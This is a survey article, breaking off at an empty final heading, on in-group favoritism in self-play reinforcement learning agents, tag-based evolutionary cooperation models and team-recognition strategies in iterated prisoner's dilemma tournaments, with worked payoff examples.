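# In-Group Favoritism Among Agents Trained by Competitive Self-Play

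## What in-group favoritism means for agents trained by self-play

In-group favoritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders who have just as much to offer. Psychologists first studied it in people. Researchers have since found similar behavior in software agents trained to play games with and against one another. Some of these agents cooperate with the agents they trained with and shut out or take advantage of others. The similarity may be superficial, and judging whether it is requires some knowledge of how the agents learn and the games they play.

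The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought more of it. This produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* that the network starts with random weights, takes in raw pixels, and outputs elementary moves such as a step to the left. The reward signal then gradually changes the network. The designer never has to supply a concept of "partner" or "group."

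*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent's partners and opponents are current or past copies of itself. Population training instead repeatedly matches several separately learning agents with one another. Köster and colleagues, for instance, trained sixteen agents at a time, each with its own network. An agent trained by pure self-play has never met an outsider, so no reward depended on how it treated one, and its behavior toward outsiders is a by-product of training. An agent trained in a population has met others and can learn to tell them apart, if something distinguishes them and using that distinction increases its reward.

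### When a partner's identity matters

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it hardly matters who the opponent is. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trace this to the minimax theorem. Let A be the table of one player's payoffs, and let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies, that is, the probabilities with which they choose their moves. Then

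max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V.

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Because the two are equal, a player with an optimal strategy secures at least V against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, V is zero, and playing each move a third of the time secures it whether the opponent is a stranger or a copy of the player.

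A third player changes this, because two players can now ally against the other. Hughes and colleagues show this with a game called Matching, in which three players each pick one of two actions and divide a single point. If all pick the same action, each gets a third. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get half each. Suppose one player always picks the same action. The other two would do best to pick the opposite action together, for half a point each, but if only one of them does so, that player gets nothing. In simulations, two independent learners moved toward the fixed player's action and ended up with a third each, unless they started out already allied. So a game can reward an alliance that learners still fail to form. Of 1,000 random three-player games that Hughes and colleagues sampled, 54 percent could put two of the players in this kind of dilemma.

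The pair faces a social dilemma, which is defined by four payoffs. R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S and players are tempted to defect by greed (T exceeds R), fear (P exceeds S) or both. Matching involves only fear. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, with T > R > P > S. Here are the row player's points in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

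| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

An agent earns more by defecting whether its partner cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

Suppose a large population is half blue and half red, and every agent meets both colors equally often. Blue agents cooperate with blue and defect on red, while red agents defect on everyone. A blue agent then averages 2 points a game and a red agent 1. This is exclusion, because the reds miss the gains from cooperation. If the reds instead cooperated with everyone, each meeting between the colors would pay blue 5 and red 0, which is exploitation. Neither arrangement is stable on its own. A blue agent that also defected on other blues would get 5 from those games instead of 3, so any account of lasting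 favoritism has to explain why blues keep cooperating with one another.

### Groups with nothing in them

The idea that such a minor marker could divide a population comes from experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues ran around 1970. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Schoolboys guessed how many dots were on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned each boy to a group at random and told him privately which group he was in, claiming that the assignment was based on his answers. Each boy then divided money between other participants, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

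The boys favored their own group even though the groups had no history or quarrel, their members never met, and no boy could award money to himself. The bias appeared even when the experimenters told participants that they had assigned the groups at random. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) adds two details that retellings often omit. Fairness also strongly influenced the awards, and many participants who discriminated cared more about the gap between the groups than about their own group's total, and would take less for their side in order to beat the other.

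Tajfel and Turner inferred that people favor their own group because they draw part of their self-image from it and want it to compare well with others. On a rival account, participants favor their own side because they expect favors back from it. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016) reviews attempts to decide between the two. When Karp and colleagues paid everyone a fixed sum, so that no favor could come back, the favoritism disappeared. Participants favored the other group when Rabbie and colleagues told them that all their money would come from it. Both results support self-interest, but Gaertner and Insko found that women favored their own group whether or not their earnings depended on anyone. Yamagishi and Mifune used a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the recipient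 has no say. The bias vanished when recipients could not tell which group the dictator belonged to, which suggests that dictators were concerned about their reputation. Durrheim and colleagues conclude that the causes are too closely linked in people to separate, since merely sorting people into groups makes them feel that they depend on one another.

Favoritism may not even require groups. In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) ran seven experiments with more than 1,400 participants, who each dealt with one other person and belonged to no group. Participants still gave 43.1 percent more money to someone whose judgment or coin flip matched their own. An older concern is that the task itself prompts the result. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, objects that participants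 cannot go by merit, need or past dealings, and so have little to act on except the group label. Tajfel and Turner had replied to an earlier form of this objection that only a tiny minority of participants guessed the hypothesis, and that not all of these acted on it. Their reply does not fully answer the objection that participants lacked other information.

Trained agents are attractive subjects for this reason. The experimenter sets an agent's reward and controls its entire history, neither of which is possible with a schoolboy. (Language models, on which researchers have also tried minimal groups, are a different matter, since they learn from human writing.)

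### Four explanations and how to separate them

If insiders fare better than outsiders, one possible reason is that the agent has a preference for them, meaning that its policy benefits insiders even when it gets nothing in return. A reinforcement learner pursues only its own reward, so a preference must come either from a designer who counts the partners' reward as part of the agent's own, or from a habit that persists after the reward that formed it is gone. The natural test is the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a reward. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* (Tremewan, 2010) used it after an experiment in which three people bargained over twelve tokens and any two of them could settle the division. When two of the three shared a taste in paintings, the third earned significantly less. This could have been because the two cared more about each other, because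 the shared label made their pairing the obvious one, or because the third person bargained from a weaker position. When each person then divided the tokens alone, outsiders still got a smaller share, so preference explained at least part of the difference. The equivalent test for a trained agent is to switch off learning and let the agent hand out a reward that does not affect its own. Since the agent's reward is the same whatever it chooses, it may favor either group by chance, so the favoritism toward insiders would have to recur over many training runs to be evidence of a preference.

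Outsiders may also fare worse merely because they do not know a convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and score a point if they choose the same one. Agents that trained together settle on a lever and score every time, while strangers can only guess and average a tenth of a point. Conventions in richer games are harder to spot. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card," while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second." Researchers can test for this by teaching the outsider the convention and changing nothing else. If the gap closes, it was caused by the outsider's unfamiliarity with the convention, not by a bias against outsiders.

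Agents may also exclude a player because the game's payoffs reward it, as they do in Matching. One can test for this by keeping the same agents and changing the game so that exclusion no longer earns them anything. It also helps to put a copy of the agent in the third seat. If two copies gang up on the third as readily as they would on a stranger, group membership does not determine whom they target.

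Finally, the agent may infer something from a visible marker. An agent that has had many good encounters with blue partners and few with red ones may learn to approach blue ones first, even though color has no effect on the payoffs. Köster and colleagues test for this by freezing an agent's policy and letting it choose between a red and a blue partner, both motionless and equally rewarding. The choice reveals a bias but doesn't show whether it is an inference or a preference. Distinguishing them requires repainting the partners to see whether the choice follows color, then giving the agent more rewarding contact with the other color. An inference should weaken with this evidence, as the bias did in their experiment, whereas a preference for insiders as such should persist.

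More than one of these can apply at once. If blue agents share a convention that red agents lack, then being blue does predict a better game, and an agent that relies on color is drawing a correct conclusion, even though color has no bearing on the rules.

### What a cross-play table can show

Researchers usually look for a gap between insiders and outsiders with cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form. Researchers train the same method several times from different random seeds, pair each resulting agent with itself and with every other, and enter the scores in a grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score.

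An invented example shows how to read such a grid. Two robots must carry ten crates through a wall that has a left door and a right door. A crate gets through only if both robots choose the same door, and each crate that gets through earns one point. A designer trains one pair of robots by self-play (run A), then trains another pair from scratch in the same way (run B).

| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B |
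|---|---|---|
| Robot from run A | 10 | 0 |
| Robot from run B | 0 | 10 |

The gap is 10, the largest possible. Run A may have settled on the left door and run B on the right. Or both runs may use the left door, but robots from run A tap the wall twice before they start, robots from run B tap three times, and any robot that does not get its own signal back stands still. Both explanations produce the same grid. We can tell them apart by pairing a robot from run A with a scripted newcomer that always uses the left door and never taps. If the runs differ only in their choice of door, this pair scores 10. If the robots check for taps, it scores 0, even though the newcomer uses the same door as a copy would. Only the robots that check for taps meet the definition of in-group favoritism.

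Behavior like the tapping does occur, and *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls it a handshake. In its example from Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen, one player sets a plate down in an odd place. A partner from the same run picks it up, but if the plate stays where it is, the first player sabotages the meal. Handshakes arise under a special kind of training that rewards agents for scoring badly with outsiders, which researchers use to generate a variety of conventions. Ordinary self-play has no such reward, so a low cross-play score between two ordinary runs is better evidence of clashing conventions than of hostility. Wolski and colleagues interpret the gap this way.

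Sabotage also produces behavior that a clash of conventions does not. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes a task in which an agent can end the game by crossing a boundary, so the share of games cut short with outsiders measures deliberate spoiling. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points to another sign, choosing actions that are worse no matter what the partner does. Lack of skill can also lower scores. Wolski and colleagues discarded half of their 22 implementations because the agents played poorly even with their own partners.

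In a two-player zero-sum game, the cross-play grid cannot show whether agents do better with their own copies than with other agents, because an agent's average result against its own copy is always zero once the two have swapped seats. Cross-play can reveal such a gap only where players can gain together, and even there self-play need not produce one. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with their own copies.

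## Simulated populations that cooperate by visible tags

In the example of blue and red agents, each blue agent could score higher by defecting on other blues as well as on reds. Biologists and social scientists have used simulated populations to study whether help within a group can still arise and last. Most of these agents do not learn. They inherit a few numbers or rules and play, and those with higher scores leave more copies of themselves. Because the agents are simple, researchers can trace exactly why insiders fare better than outsiders.

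### Donating to similar strangers

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated agents that remember nobody and rarely meet the same partner twice. Each agent has a tag t, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance T of zero or more. When agent A gets a chance to help agent B, it does so only if

|t(A) − t(B)| ≤ T(A).

Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c = 0.1 and raises the recipient's by b = 1. An agent with tag 0.500 and tolerance 0.020 would help one with tag 0.515 but not one with tag 0.530. Help need not be mutual, since an agent at 0.515 with a tolerance of only 0.010 would receive help from the first agent but give none back.

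In each generation, each of the 100 agents gets three chances to help, each time with a random partner. The program then compares each agent with another one and gives an offspring to whichever has the higher score, so the best agents average two offspring and the worst none. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and tolerance, except that one in ten gets a new random tag and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance. Riolo and colleagues note that this procedure also describes learning by imitation, in which an agent copies the tag and tolerance of another agent that did better.

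Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents helped in 73.6 percent of meetings. They were favoring insiders, since they got nothing back from the agents they helped.

At the start of a run, agents help in about two thirds of meetings because the initial tolerances are wide. A random tolerance covers a distance d with probability 1 − d, and two random tags are on average a third apart. Agents with low tolerance then accept help from the tolerant ones and give little, so they multiply. In a typical run, the average tolerance fell from 0.5 to 0.02 by generation 70, and the rate of help fell to 43 percent. By then, chance had produced a few small groups whose tags were so close that even intolerant members helped one another. An agent that meets only its own group gives three times and receives three times on average, for a score of 3 × 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.7, while an agent with a tag far from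 everyone else's gets nothing. One group soon grew to 75 or 80 percent of the population.

The outsiders are mostly newborn agents whose tags have mutated. A tenth of all offspring get a random tag, so at most about 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) of meetings are between two agents that have kept the group's tag. When Riolo and colleagues gave agents ten chances to help per generation instead of three, agents helped in 79.2 percent of meetings, so insiders must have helped one another nearly every time they met.

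No group stays dominant, however. The average tolerance in a dominant group drifts upward, from 0.010 when the group takes over to 0.027 at its end. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to get help from the group but whose tolerance is too low to return it. The mutant scores up to 3.0, while the others score 2.7. Reproduction depends on which agent scored higher, not by how much, so this small lead is enough for the mutant to spread. Its descendants share its tag, so they help one another but not the old group. The rate of help drops sharply while the two groups coexist, then recovers as the new group replaces the old one. In the run that Riolo and colleagues illustrate, this happened at generations 226 and 356.

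Tolerance drifts upward because the program does not let it fall below zero. When it is close to zero, random changes raise it more often than they lower it. Traulsen and Schuster solved a smaller version of the model mathematically in *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) and traced these "tides of tolerance" to this excess of upward changes.

The high rate of help also depends on the settings. With one or two chances to help per generation, the rate stays below 5 percent. Raising the cost of helping from 0.1 to 0.3 makes almost no difference, but the rate is 24.7 percent at a cost of 0.5 and only 2.2 percent at 0.6. If agents are more likely to copy a better agent the larger its lead, the rate with a single chance per generation is 49 percent, compared with 2 percent under the standard copying rule.

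### Agents that could not refuse

More seriously, the lower limit on tolerance forces agents with identical tags to help each other, because their tags are at distance zero and no agent has a tolerance below zero. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that this rule had built cooperation into the model, because most agents ended up with the same tag and therefore could not cheat. They repeated the simulation, changing only the limit, so that tolerance could fall just below zero and an agent with a negative tolerance helped nobody. The rate of help fell from 73.6 percent to 1.48 percent.

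Roberts and Sherratt explained that in the original model, agents with the same tag also shared the rule of helping one another. Once an agent could inherit the tag without the rule, the tag no longer predicted whether its bearer would help, and agents that took help without giving any spread through every group.

Riolo and colleagues reproduced the collapse, but replied that it depended on how often mutation created agents that never help, which was often in the modified model. An agent with zero tolerance passes on a changed tolerance one time in ten, and half of those changes are downward, so one in twenty of its offspring would refuse everyone. When they weakened the bias toward refusal, or made refusal a separate inherited trait, cooperation could emerge again, to an extent that depended on costs, the number of meetings and the method of reproduction. They also distinguished the stability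 of one group from the rate of help in the whole population, since cheats can invade any group, but another group with more reliable helpers can then replace it.

They also denied that cooperation was built in, since their model produced very little of it when meetings were few or costs were high. This is the weaker part of the reply. It shows that forced help between identical agents is not enough to produce a high rate of cooperation, but Roberts and Sherratt had shown that the published rate depended on that help.

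### Why the helpers never win for good

Both sides accepted that cheats can invade any one group, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a share p of an agent's meetings are with its own tag group, and in each round it has one chance to give help and one to receive it. Helping takes c from the giver and adds b to the recipient. If everyone in the group helps, a member earns p(b − c) per round. A member that keeps the tag but refuses to help earns pb, which is pc more, regardless of the group's size or the value of the help. Because an agent can gain by changing its behavior alone, a population of agents that help their own tag is not an equilibrium.

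Cooperation can last only if it keeps moving to new tags. As refusers take over a group, the help they depend on disappears and everyone with that tag earns close to zero. A few helpers with a new tag can then do better, because they help one another but not the refusers, who have a different tag. Their group grows until a refuser appears in it too. New tags therefore have to appear faster than refusers do. In their overview of the debate in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) report that cooperation can predominate even without forced help if tags mutate faster than strategies. If a successful tag instead spreads to everyone, agents that carry it but do not cooperate can then spread.

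The turnover of tags protects helpers in this process, so giving agents fixed colors and letting only their behavior adapt removes that protection. Some deep-learning agents that see color still favor their own color under these conditions, so something other than tag turnover must cause their favoritism.

An agent can carry a tag but behave differently from others that carry it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that avoids this weakness by showing each agent how similar the two agents' policies are. Each policy is a single threshold, and the agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both agents have a threshold of 1, they always cooperate, and each earns 3 in this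 version of the game.

If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the thresholds are 0.1 apart and that agent defects 20 percent of the time. It gains 1 point from each defection, or 0.2 on average. But the other agent also observes a greater difference and defects 10 percent of the time. The first agent loses 3 points each time this happens, or 0.3 on average. Its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, though not an easy one to learn. Policies that started at random and took turns adapting to each other generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation after pretraining that taught them to cooperate with copies and defect on random policies. Programs that recognize their own team by its moves use a different kind of signal, one that is part of their behavior.

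### Four colors on a grid

In 2006, Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a new model that didn't assume similar agents must help one another. Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, and each plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbors, up to four in all. An agent inherits one of four colors, a rule for neighbors of its own color (help or refuse) and a separate rule for all others. The two rules combine into four strategies. The grid starts empty, and the simulation runs for 2,000 cycles. The table shows the average share of each strategy over the last 100 cycles.

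| Strategy | Own color | Other colors | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group helper ("ethnocentric") | helps | refuses | 75% |
| Universal helper ("humanitarian") | helps | helps | 15% |
| Selfish | refuses | refuses | 8% |
| Out-group helper ("traitorous") | refuses | helps | 2% |

In each cycle, one random newcomer arrives in an empty cell. Every agent begins the cycle with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbor lowers that chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. If an agent reproduces, its offspring goes into an adjacent empty cell, and each of the offspring's traits has a 0.5 percent chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying. Doubling or halving the main parameters barely changed the shares.

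An agent with three neighbors and one empty cell beside it has a 12 percent chance of reproducing if no one helps. If it exchanges help with all three neighbors, its chance is 12 + 3 × (3 − 1) = 18 percent. A selfish agent among three helpers has the highest chance, 21 percent. But offspring settle beside their parent and behave like it, so a selfish agent soon has fewer helpers around it, while a helper has more.

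Color starts to matter where groups meet. Suppose an in-group helper and a universal helper of different colors are neighbors, and each also exchanges help with two neighbors of its own color. The in-group helper receives help from the universal helper but gives none back, so its chance of reproducing is 12 + 4 + 3 = 19 percent, while the universal helper's is 12 + 4 − 1 = 15 percent. The in-group helper exploits the universal helper, whereas two in-group helpers of different colors do not help each other. The timing in the simulations fits this account. Universal helpers compete strongly until around cycle 300, when the grid fills up and groups of different colors meet, and in-group helpers pull ahead only after that. In runs without in-group helpers, universal helpers dominate.

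Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, tested which parts of the model were responsible for cooperation. They removed the colors, the placement of offspring next to their parents, or both, and ran each version 30 times for 1,000 cycles at six ratios of benefit to cost. When offspring went to random cells, cooperation never took hold, with or without colors. When offspring stayed close, cooperation rose to about the same level in both versions. Once the grid had filled up, it declined without colors but held steady with them. The proportion of cooperation in these two versions differed by over 40 percent when the benefit was twice the cost, but the difference nearly vanished when the benefit was four times the cost.

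Colors therefore helped to preserve cooperation but did not create it. Kaznatcheev and Shultz also question the idea that in-group helpers drive out universal helpers, because unconditional cooperation declines on a full grid even without colors, and so without in-group helpers. In their account, universal helpers cannot avoid neighbors that refuse to help, while in-group helpers sustain themselves partly by exploiting universal helpers of other colors.

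The grid also makes color a good indicator of kinship. In the standard model, 89 percent of neighbors with the same color descend from the same newcomer, and 95 percent of related neighbors share a color. An agent that helps its own color is therefore mostly helping its relatives, many of them exact copies. If the simulation also includes agents that can recognize relatives directly, those agents make up 76 percent of the population and in-group helpers only 16 percent. So the model explains favoritism toward kin better than it explains the favoritism of Tajfel's schoolboys, whose groups were not based on descent.

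Other variants show how much the result depends on the setting. In McAvity and colleagues' grid model, each agent inherits a list of which tags to help and which to refuse, and does not compare a partner's tag with its own. Where helping reduced the helper's payoff only slightly, the surviving agents still helped only their own tag, so this kind of favoritism does not require an agent to know which group it belongs to. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) had agents play the Snowdrift game, in which the best response is always to do the opposite of one's partner, on a grid where some cells are permanently empty. When there were many tags, helping reduced the helper's payoff only slightly, and the empty cells were not too tightly clustered, universal helpers came to dominate and in-group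 helpers declined.

All of these agents are born with their tags. In *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* by Hales and Edmonds (2018), agents have a fixed ethnicity but can change their cultural markers during their lifetimes, and the in-group comes to be defined mainly by those markers.

### From inheritance to learning

Evolution can favor an agent that harms itself to help its copies, because the copies pass on the same rule. A reinforcement learner gets no such benefit from a copy's success, so favoritism among learners needs a different explanation. One possible explanation is the way they remember outsiders.

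Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, modeled a bias that psychologists have observed in people, who find it harder to tell outsiders apart than members of their own group. The model has 1,000 agents, each of which plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same ten neighbors. A random tag puts each agent in one of two groups. Nobody inherits a strategy. An agent instead keeps two estimates for each partner: p is the probability that the partner cooperates when the agent does, and q is the probability that the partner cooperates when the agent defects. Each estimate is the number of times the partner cooperated in that situation plus 1, divided by the number of times the situation occurred plus 2. The agent cooperates if

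pb − c > qb.

With b = 3 and c = 1, p must exceed q by more than 1/3 for an agent to cooperate. Both estimates start at 1/2, so agents begin by defecting. After five mutual defections, q has fallen to 1/7 (about 0.14) while p is still 0.5, and the difference is large enough for the agent to try cooperating. Agents that kept separate estimates for every neighbor ended up cooperating about 84 percent of the time, equally often within and between groups.

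Montrey and Shultz then made agents keep a single pair of estimates for the entire out-group. At first this increased cooperation with outsiders, because an agent with about five outsider neighbors could learn from all five in a single round. But defections kept occurring, since agents made the wrong move 1 percent of the time and inexperienced newcomers regularly replaced old agents. When an insider defected, the agent lowered its estimate for only that partner, and the two could recover, but when an outsider defected, the agent lowered its estimate for all outsiders and began to defect on neighbors that had done nothing. Those neighbors then retaliated against the agent's whole group. Cooperation between the groups broke down, while cooperation within them survived.

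Agents here favor their own group because they infer that outsiders will defect, and the inference is self-fulfilling. The tags are random, and outsiders are at first no less cooperative than insiders, but once retaliation has spread, an agent that expects outsiders to defect is usually right. More contact with outsiders would not correct the belief unless they cooperated during that contact. Favoritism shrank when the benefit of cooperation was larger relative to what the cooperator gave up. It also shrank when there were more groups, because fewer of an agent's neighbors then shared a memory. Having fewer neighbors reduced favoritism with twenty groups but not with two, even when each agent had only three neighbors.

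Reputation can have a similar effect if the rules for judging agents depend on group membership. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* by Smit and Santos (2024), a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5 play a game in which a donor can give up a payoff of 1 to give a recipient 10. The agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Here, the situation is whether the partner belongs to the agent's own group and whether the partner's reputation is good or bad. After each game, a fixed norm assigns the donor a new reputation. Under stern judging, donors get a good reputation for helping recipients with a good reputation or refusing those with a bad one, and a bad reputation for doing the opposite. Under image scoring, donors get a good reputation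 for helping and a bad one for refusing, regardless of the recipient's reputation.

Smit and Santos measured how often donors helped and how fairly the benefits were distributed, which they defined as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. The second measure is necessary because the groups differ in size, so a high rate of cooperation can hide almost complete exclusion of the smaller one. Suppose every agent helped all insiders and no outsiders. A majority agent has 44 insiders among the other 49 agents, and a minority agent has only 4. Donors would then help in 82 percent of meetings, but minority agents would earn only one eleventh as much as majority agents.

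When stern judging applied to everyone, agents learned to cooperate often and fairly. When it applied only within groups and image scoring applied between them, some populations still reached that outcome, but many settled into cooperation that benefited only the majority. The learning method was the same in both cases, so the incentives created by the norms caused the difference. The designer of such a reputation system can therefore produce favoritism without building any preference into the agents.

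### A reward that counts relatives

A designer can also make agents care about one another directly. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent an artificial genotype, which is a list of numbers, and define the similarity h of two agents as the fraction of positions at which their lists match. The genotypes 1111 and 1110, for instance, have a similarity of 3/4. An agent's "inclusive reward" is its own payoff plus the payoff of every other agent, each multiplied by its similarity to the agent. In a game between two agents, this is

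inclusive reward = own payoff + h × partner's payoff.

Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, so it changes the agent's inclusive reward by hb − c. The agent should therefore cooperate whenever

c < hb.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which states when natural selection favors helping a relative. If b = 3 and c = 1, an agent in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma earns 2 if both cooperate, 3 if only its partner does, −1 if only it does, and 0 if both defect. With a similarity of 3/4, the inclusive rewards are as follows.

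| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + ¾ × 2 = 3.5 | −1 + ¾ × 3 = 1.25 |
| Defect | 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 2.25 | 0 |

Cooperating now gives the agent 1.25 more inclusive reward than defecting, whatever the partner does. With a similarity of 1/4, cooperating would change the inclusive reward by ¼ × 3 − 1 = −0.25, so the agent should defect. The threshold similarity is c/b, or one third. Agents above it have no reason to cheat, unlike the helpers in a tag population, so their cooperation is an equilibrium and does not depend on new tags.

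Rosseau and colleagues tested the rule with 64 Q-learning agents, one for each genotype of six genes with two variants each. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see anyone's genotype, so each had to learn from its rewards how to treat each opponent. Cooperation appeared at the levels of similarity the rule predicts. Without the inclusive reward, all the agents defected. If b is 2.5 and c is 1, for example, the threshold is 0.4, and an agent should cooperate with the 41 of its 63 opponents that share at least three genes with it.

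In another experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart and used one strategy for everyone. Rosseau and colleagues placed them in eight communities, each with its own genotype, and varied the number of connections between communities. The inclusive reward produced more cooperation than ordinary rewards did, especially when most connections stayed within a community. As on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, agents that cannot recognize relatives can still benefit them if most of the agents they meet are relatives.

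The designer wrote this favoritism into the reward. It need not divide a population into separate groups. Rosseau and colleagues describe a case in which type A shares 60 percent of its genes with each of types B and C, while B and C share only 20 percent with each other. If scarce resources made cooperation worthwhile only above a similarity of 0.5, A would cooperate with both, while B and C would be adversaries. A might then mediate between them, or help one eliminate the other, because losing one related type would harm it less than losing both. This scenario is so far only a proposal for a planned experiment in a larger simulated world where agents gather food, fight and reproduce.

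## Prisoner's dilemma programs that recognize their own team

A cheat in a tag population can carry the right tag and still refuse to help, because tags are not tied to behavior. Players who meet for many rounds can instead use their moves as the signal. In 2004, researchers at the University of Southampton won a well-known programming tournament this way.

The tournament marked the twentieth anniversary of Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod had invited researchers to submit programs to play the game, and both of his tournaments were won by tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. The new tournament used the payoffs from the earlier example (5, 3, 1 and 0), and every program again played every other. But the organizers added a league with noise, in which a move was occasionally switched to its opposite, and they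 let each entrant submit several programs. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival teams themselves, count 112 Southampton programs among the 223 entries in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### A password made of moves

*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the winning design, which the researchers entered themselves. They entered four teams of 28 programs, each with a leader and ordinary members. Every program began each match with a fixed sequence of seven moves, and leaders used a different sequence from ordinary members. Two ordinary members that recognized each other cooperated for the rest of the match. An ordinary member that recognized its leader kept cooperating while the leader defected. Ordinary members defected against everyone else for the rest of the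 match. Against outsiders, the leader cooperated for two moves and then played tit-for-tat.

Suppose ordinary members open with D C C D D C C and leaders open with C D D C C D D, where C means cooperate and D means defect. Suppose also that a match lasts 200 rounds without noise. These sequences are invented, but they fit the team's code. The scores are as follows.

| Match | First player | Second player |
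|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member and ordinary member | 594 | 594 |
| Leader and ordinary member | 985 | 15 |
| Ordinary member and tit-for-tat | 214 | 209 |
| Leader and tit-for-tat | 594 | 594 |
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | 600 | 600 |

In the seven opening rounds, two ordinary members both defect three times and both cooperate four times, which gives each 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 15 points. They then cooperate for the remaining 193 rounds at 3 points each, so each finishes with 594. Against tit-for-tat, an ordinary member and its opponent each get 17 points from the opening. The member defects in round 8 while tit-for-tat is still cooperating, so the member gets 5 points and tit-for-tat gets 0. Both defect in the remaining 192 rounds.

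Ordinary members' sacrifice for their leader lowers the team's total. A leader and an ordinary member earn 1,000 points between them, compared with 1,188 for two ordinary members. But the program with the highest individual score wins the tournament, and a leader scores 985 points against an ordinary member, while tit-for-tat scores 209.

Noise threatens the password. Rogers and colleagues assumed that one move in ten comes out wrong. Two programs would then both complete a seven-move opening without error only 23 percent of the time (0.9¹⁴). The team therefore used a Hamming code, a method that engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. Of the 128 possible sequences of seven moves, the code uses only 16, chosen so that any two differ in at least three places. If one move goes wrong, the result is still closer to the intended sequence than to any other in the code, so the program can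 correct it. Recognition now requires at most one error in each player's opening, which has a probability of

(0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶)² ≈ 0.72.

Error correction also makes false recognition easier. Two of the 16 sequences belong to the team, so an outsider that opened at random would pass for a member one time in eight. In *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) describe testing the sequences against 18 standard strategies and keeping the two that worked best. Ordinary members also kept monitoring play after the opening and started to defect if a supposed teammate did not cooperate.

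Noise lowers outsiders' scores more than a team's. After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat programs retaliate against each other, and their scores fall toward the random-play average of 2.25 points a round. Two team members that have recognized each other ignore accidental defections and average about 2.89.

In the league without noise, Southampton programs took the first three places. The winner scored 117,057 points, 16 percent more than the best outsider's 100,611. That outsider was a "grim trigger," which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Slany and Kienreich attribute its success to the Southampton programs. Half the field defected on every outsider, so a program that never tried to restore cooperation lost the least. A Southampton leader also won the league with noise.

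### Winning by numbers

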